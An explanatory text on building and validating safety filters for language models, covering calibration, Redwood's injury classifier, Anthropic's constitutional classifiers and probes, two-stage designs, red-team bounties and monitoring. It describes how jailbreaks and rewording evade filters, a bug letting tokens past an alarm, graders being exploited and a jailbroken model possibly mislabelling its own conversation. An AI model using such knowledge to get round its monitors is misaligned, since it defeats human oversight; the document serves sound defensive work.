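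Calibration examples also go out of date. Jawad and colleagues warn that a change in the attacks, the users or the judge model can invalidate their certificate, and that the certificate doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the filter. Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, and the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. These were hard cases, because the model's error rate on the new data was above the target before any filtering.

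Adjusting the threshold after each observed error failed on the same 14 transfers, although it helped when the data changed gradually. The published formula appears to have the wrong sign, because it releases more outputs after too many errors. It's therefore unclear how far the result can be trusted. The method also needs to know whether each released output was wrong. For rare unsafe outputs, a developer would learn this only by auditing live traffic, usually too late to adjust the threshold.

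Weighted calibration can repair some changes. Each calibration example gets a weight w equal to how common its type is in use divided by how common it is in the calibration set. The condition for the threshold becomes

(w₁L₁(τ) + … + wₙLₙ(τ) + w)/(w₁ + … + wₙ + w) ≤ α,

where w without a subscript is the weight of the new output. Feng and colleagues suggest calculating weights from features such as the app, the device or the language. This works if the mix of types changes while harmful and harmless cases within each type stay the same.

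The weights help less when a type of unsafe output is rare in the calibration set. Suppose 990 of 1,000 unsafe calibration outputs are in English and 10 are in Turkish, but half of the unsafe outputs in use are in Turkish. Each Turkish example then gets a weight of 50, and the weights still add up to 1,000. For a new Turkish output, the left side of the condition is at least 50/1,050, or 4.8%, so a filter with a 1% target miss rate would have to flag every Turkish output, safe or unsafe. If the calibration set had no Turkish examples, no finite weight could correct for that.

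Feng and colleagues cap their weights so that a few examples don't have enormous influence and make the threshold unstable. But if the correct weight for Turkish failures is 50 and the cap is 10, those failures count for too little and the guarantee no longer holds exactly.

Finding the right weights for a miss rate poses a more basic difficulty. Feng and colleagues estimate from unlabelled traffic how often people use each app, which suits a bound on harm per action. A bound on the miss rate needs the mix of types among unsafe outputs, and ordinary traffic doesn't show that. For example, Turkish could account for 5% of all conversations but half of the unsafe ones. Weights also can't correct for a new jailbreak that matches old ones on every recorded feature but gets a much lower score from the predictor.

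## Deciding whether the predictor can serve as a filter

A threshold's guarantee holds only while future outputs resemble the ones used to set it, and blocking tends to change them. Before letting a predictor block anything, a developer therefore also needs to know how well it performs on live traffic and how long it withstands people trying to evade it.

### What changes when a predictor starts to block

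When a filter blocks a request, the user can reword it and try again. If the filter misses 10% of unsafe outputs and every attempt has the same independent chance of getting through, a user who tries ten times has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. With a miss rate of 1%, the chance is about 10%. Real attempts aren't independent, since many rewordings fail for the same reason. But a user who finds one that works can reuse it and share it, and the miss rate for that wording is close to 100%.

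Other users stop making unsafe requests because they expect a block, which can make a good filter look worse. In the running example, a filter with 90% recall and a 0.05% false positive rate flags 90 unsafe outputs and 500 safe ones, so its precision is 15%. If half the unsafe requests stop, it flags 45 unsafe outputs and the same 500 safe ones. Its precision drops to 8%, although its recall and false positive rate haven't changed.

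The developer can also undermine the filter by tuning the guarded model on the filter's scores, for example by rewarding answers that score low. Suppose the model would otherwise produce 100 unsafe outputs, 90 of which the filter catches. Tuning removes 99% of the kinds it catches and none of the kinds it misses. About 11 unsafe outputs remain, and the filter catches only about one. Its recall has fallen from 90% to about 8%, and users still receive the same 10 unsafe outputs. If tuning instead led the model to phrase 20 of the 90 in ways that the filter misses, users would receive 30. A developer who trains on the filter's scores should audit the model with a separately trained detector that is not used in the tuning.

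Blocked outputs also disappear from the log unless the developer stores them, and the developer can't train a replacement filter on the outputs that remain, as explained earlier. Someone also has to review the stored outputs, because 500 of the 590 blocked outputs in the example above are safe. If the developer retrains on the assumption that every blocked output was unsafe, 85% of the new "unsafe" labels will be wrong, and the next filter will probably repeat the old one's false alarms.

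### Redwood's attempt at a very low miss rate

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to build a filter that almost never misses. A language model added one sentence to short pieces of fan fiction, and a classifier had to reject any added sentence in which a character was injured.

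On about 100,000 random test cases, the final classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious ones, a miss rate of 0.08% (95% interval roughly 0.01% to 0.3%). To achieve this, it rejected anything that scored above 0.18%, including about a quarter of the harmless sentences. This did little harm to quality because the model could write another sentence. In direct comparisons, people preferred the filtered version 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. A chatbot that blocks a user's question can't replace it with another, and in the running example a false positive rate of 25% would mean 250,000 false alarms.

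The team also paid contractors to write injurious sentences that the classifier accepted, then trained it on those sentences. Afterwards, contractors took an average of 44 minutes to find a new failure, up from 20. With a tool that suggested edits, they took 26 minutes, up from 13. But the classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 random cases both before and after this training.

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published later in 2022, says the project fell well short of its aim and the original announcement was too positive. One researcher found a blatant failure in about 40 minutes. The team suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising the distinctive style of the contractors' examples. The team had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with its best tool, so contractors could keep using the same few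 tricks. It recommended retraining much more often and rewarding contractors for the worst failures instead of borderline ones. The team then moved to simpler tasks in which a program could check for failures.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic's filter is meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a much more serious harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. The training data came from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A model without safety training wrote prompts and answers for each kind, and software then translated, paraphrased and disguised them to add variety. The developers added harmless text collected from contractors rather than from production traffic. This avoids the feedback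 from blocking described above, but makes the training data less like real use.

When the developers left out the text generated from the permitted kinds of content, the classifiers caught a much smaller share of attacks at the same false positive limit. Without harmless chemistry examples, for instance, a classifier may have trouble telling weapons chemistry from chemistry in general.

The best-known result comes from a prototype filter that Anthropic tested by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. However, the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

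A later version blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone, and raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. That increase is about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. This version also covered only chemical weapons, and human testers didn't attack it in that study. An improved version with the prototype's wider scope refused about 1.74% of traffic.

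The false positive rate varied widely with the type of question. The chemical-weapons classifiers flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. They also blocked 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry conversations, in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused. An overall refusal rate can easily hide a high false positive rate on one type of question. If questions like GPQA's made up 0.1% of traffic, blocking 26% of them would add only 0.026 percentage points to the total. At the same level of protection, larger classifiers generally had fewer false positives on both question sets, which suggests that the smaller ones weren't good enough at chemistry.

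### Putting a cheap probe in front

The first version also added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. A linear probe needs far less, because it computes a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model has already produced. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) trained several probes on about 70,000 generated prompts, half of them requests for help with biological weapons. It scored each detector by its recall at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, spaced logarithmically so that the low rates counted as much as the high ones.

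A probe that averaged the activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier, probably because one dangerous passage in a long prompt hardly changes the average. A better probe scored each token separately and took the highest value of a moving average of the scores. It performed about as well as a separate classifier that uses 2% as much compute as the guarded model. Retraining a copy of the guarded model's last layer worked better still and slightly outperformed a separate classifier that uses 25% as much compute.

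They then used each detector as the first of two stages. If the first stage uses c₁ compute per prompt, the second uses c₂, and the first passes on a share f of harmless prompts, the average compute per prompt is about c₁ + f·c₂. The best combinations cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of performance. Some did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone, because the weaker detector screened out more of that classifier's false alarms than of its correct detections. The main reservation is that nobody had attacked these probes directly; the attacks in the test data came from people trying to beat other classifiers.

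*Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) puts such a probe into Anthropic's production design. The probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but each training label applies to a whole exchange. Ordinary training would push scores up on the harmless opening of an exchange that later turns harmful. To prevent this, the developers weight the loss at token t in proportion to

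exp(z_t/τ),

where z_t is the probe's log-odds averaged over the last 16 tokens and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Low scores on a harmless opening then cost almost nothing, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange costs a lot.

When the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier that evaluates the prompt and answer together. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. In a month-long silent run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, in which a fast first classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology.

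The next table compares this system with three earlier designs. Anthropic counts an attack as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | High-risk attacks found | Testers' queries | Attacks per 1,000 queries | Refusals on live traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
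| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier reading both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The fall in compute is large and clear. The evidence on robustness is weaker because it depends on few successful attacks. If the first and last designs were equally robust, a split of successful attacks at least this favourable to the last design would still occur about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards between tests. Refusals had already fallen from 0.38% to 0.073% with the older design, so most of the total drop to 0.05% doesn't come from the probe.

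The first row also casts doubt on the prototype's result. Once Anthropic set the original design's thresholds for practical use, testers found four universal jailbreaks, after an average of 27 hours. They found none against the third and fourth designs in the bounty programme, but experts outside the programme found some against the third, using automated tools and a lot of effort. All these figures come from Anthropic. The UK and US governments' AI institutes also attacked versions of the system, but the paper doesn't report their results separately.

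### The arithmetic of two stages

Suppose two stages each have 95% recall, with false positive rates of 5% and 1%, and the system blocks an output only if both flag it. If their errors are independent, the combined recall is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and the combined false positive rate is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%. In the running example, the second stage runs on about 50,000 outputs instead of a million, and the system blocks 90 unsafe outputs and 500 safe ones.

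Errors are rarely independent, and the effect of overlap depends on how the developer combines the stages.

| How the errors overlap | Recall if both must flag | False positive rate if both must flag | Recall if either can block | False positive rate if either can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90.25% | 0.05% | 99.75% | 5.95% |
| As much as possible | 95% | 1% | 95% | 5% |
| Not at all | 90% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

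When both stages must flag an output, an unsafe output escapes if either stage misses it, so recall is higher when the stages miss the same cases. Recall stays between 90% and 95% however much the misses overlap. Overlap in false alarms is a much bigger concern. If the first stage also flags every safe output that the second stage flags, the system raises about 10,000 false alarms instead of 500.

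If either stage can block an output, shared misses are far more harmful. When each stage misses one unsafe output in 20, the two together let through one in 400 if their misses are independent, but one in 20 if their misses are identical. In the identical case, the second detector adds no recall, and a developer who multiplies the two miss rates would understate the true rate twentyfold.

A developer should not assume that two stages make independent errors, because classifiers trained on the same generated text are likely to miss some of the same cases. On Anthropic's red-team data, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also worked better than combining two classifiers. The developers chose the combination weights on the test data, so the gain may be slightly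 overstated, although equal weights did almost as well. To measure a two-stage system's recall, the developer should run both stages on the same unsafe cases and calculate the fraction that both flag.

Lowering the first stage's threshold usually makes sense, because passing an output to the second stage doesn't block it. Suppose this gives the first stage 99% recall and a 10% false positive rate, and the second stage stays the same. If the two stages' errors are independent, overall recall rises to 94% and the overall false positive rate doubles to 0.1%. The second stage must also process twice as many outputs.

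All these figures can be too optimistic when someone deliberately attacks the system. If an attacker finds a way to cut the first stage's recall to 20%, the system's recall can't exceed 20%, however good the second stage is. Cunningham and colleagues warn about this weakness. The first stage therefore needs its own adversarial tests.

### What random samples and attackers each measure

A recall audit on random outputs measures the share of unsafe outputs in present traffic that the filter misses, while adversarial testing measures how much work it takes to find a miss. Redwood's training on contractors' examples made attacks slower without reducing misses on random cases. The final classifier missed fewer than one in 1,000 random injurious cases, yet a contractor with the right tool could get past it in under half an hour.

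Audits and adversarial tests can give different results because attackers don't sample from ordinary traffic. A wording that appears once in ten billion outputs has no effect on an audit, but an attacker may find it in an afternoon. Conversely, a filter might miss most unsafe outputs in Turkish and still do well in adversarial tests if none of the testers wrote Turkish.

A rate of attacks per query isn't a miss rate either. Anthropic's test found 0.0051 attacks per 1,000 queries, but each attack is a method, and one method can produce any number of unsafe answers. Attacks per hour of effort are somewhat easier to interpret. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production design and found one high-risk attack, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 300 hours to one per 69,000 hours. These estimates apply only to people with similar skills, tools and rewards.

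### An acceptance procedure

The following procedure runs the least harmful and least expensive tests first. The limits are examples for the running case, and a developer should set its own in writing before the first step.

| Step | Evidence required | Result that should stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running on live traffic | A month of scores without blocking, labels on every flagged output, and a recall audit of the rest | Flags on more than 0.1% of outputs, or recall below the target or too uncertain to judge |
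| Audit by subgroup and language | False positive rate and recall for each language, subject and type of user | More than 1% of harmless outputs flagged in any group, or a supported language with no measured recall |
| Held-out kinds of failure | Recall on each known kind when the training data contain none of it | Recall below 80% on any severe kind |
| Adversarial testing | At least 3,000 hours of attacks on the complete system by people who didn't build it | A universal jailbreak, or a rate of high-risk attacks that could exceed one per 1,000 hours |
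| Limited release | What at least 59 users do after the filter correctly blocks them | Any of them getting an unsafe answer by trying again |

The filter runs silently first, flagging outputs without blocking them, because users can't react to a filter that doesn't block. This also tests it on real traffic, where Anthropic's systems produced far fewer false positives than on difficult benchmarks. But unsafe outputs still reach users during the test, so another safeguard has to stay in place for severe harms. If that safeguard is an older filter, the developer should also run the new filter on everything the old one blocks to check whether it catches the same cases.

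In the subgroup audit, the share of outputs flagged in each group again gives an upper limit on false alarms without any labelling. If none of 300 harmless outputs from a group are flagged, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the group's false positive rate. Recall is harder to measure, because there may be no known failures in a small language. Translated examples can partly make up for this, though they won't contain the slang and local references that real users write. If graduate chemists get too many false alarms, a developer may want to exempt verified users from blocking, but should still log the alerts.

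A predictor must do well on held-out failures to serve as a filter, but that result alone is weak evidence that it will work. Anthropic's first classifiers blocked over 95% of attacks built with techniques missing from their training data, yet the two families of attack mentioned earlier still got through. The 5,681 attacks in that test were also all attempts to get answers to the same ten questions, so the test covered far fewer than 5,681 distinct cases.

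The 3,000-hour figure for adversarial testing also comes from the rule of three. If testers find no high-risk attack in 3,000 hours, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that similar testers would find fewer than one per 1,000 hours. After one success, supporting the same claim takes about 4,700 hours, so Anthropic's 1,736 hours with one success would not be enough. Limiting the rate of successes seems more sensible than requiring zero, because any filter can meet a zero-success requirement if the test is short enough.

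Testers need to attack the whole system that users will interact with. In Anthropic's first programme, one apparent universal jailbreak exploited a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had raised an alarm. The tests should also include long conversations. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports that the company warns that a model may handle a first message well and respond badly by the fifth, and recommends checking AI graders against human experts. Checking the graders matters here because many of the best-scoring reports in Anthropic's programme had exploited the automated grading instead of beating the classifiers. When the developer fixes a weakness, new testers should repeat the attack in their own way, since the retrained filter may have learned only the first testers' style.

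A limited release is meant to show what people do after a block. It covers a random share of users, not of outputs, so that each person gets consistent treatment. It can't measure recall, because a filter catches only about 90 unsafe outputs per million. If none of 59 correctly blocked users gets an unsafe answer by trying again, the success rate for such users is below 5% with 95% confidence. Finding 59 such users takes about 66 million outputs across the whole service if the release covers 1% of users. For rarer harms, a limited release can reveal complaints and technical faults, but not much about attackers.

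### Monitoring and withdrawal

A filter can stop working without anyone noticing. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. The gap began in May 2025 and lasted 11 months, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging of alerts on platforms where about 50,000 contractors rated the models' answers.

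Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 rescore all the exchanges. It flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from the company's own staff, 378 from deliberate attack exercises, and 62 from other sources. People read those 62 and a sample of 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly worrying misuse. The company still raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible", and said that similar unknown problems had become more likely.

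A filter for rare failures raises few alerts even when it works, so people can easily mistake a lack of alerts for safety. Regularly sending known unsafe test cases through every route into the system would probably have revealed the fault on the first day. The developer should watch for other changes too.

| What to watch | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Known unsafe test cases sent through the live system | One gets through or leaves no log entry | Treat it as an outage and restrict the service until fixed |
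| Share of outputs flagged, by language and subject | It doubles or halves compared with silent running | Label recent flags, then adjust the threshold or retrain |
| Random audit of unflagged outputs | More misses than the plan allows | Retrain and carry out a new audit |
| Reports of attacks | One method works on most forbidden requests | Fix it by a set deadline or withdraw the service |
| The guarded model or the safety definition | Any change | Return to silent running |

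The last row matters especially for probes. A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, so they may be useless for the next model, even if the text of the answers hardly changes.

The share of outputs flagged is the easiest quantity to track, but it can't reveal new misses. In the running example, the filter flags 590 outputs per million, and chance alone would make that number vary by about 24. If a new jailbreak produces 100 unsafe outputs and the filter misses them all, the number of flags doesn't change.

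A second detector that reads what the filter let through can help. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each answer, Claude gets a short instruction to assess the conversation and returns the type of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence reason. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that these assessments lead to review but don't block anything. On Claude Fable 5, the assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

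These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, not recall. If the stronger classifier finds only half of all harmful conversations, self-assessment's true recall could be anywhere from 39% to 89%, depending on how many of the other half it catches. A jailbreak that gets Claude to answer might also get it to call the conversation safe. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that the method exposed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and a filter's own alerts can't reveal the misuse it misses.

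Withdrawing a failed filter should mean going back to an earlier filter that still works, limiting the dangerous subject to verified users, or taking the model offline. Just switching the filter off would let more unsafe outputs through. The developer should choose among these three options before release and name the person who can order the withdrawal, because the decision may have to be made within hours of the first report.
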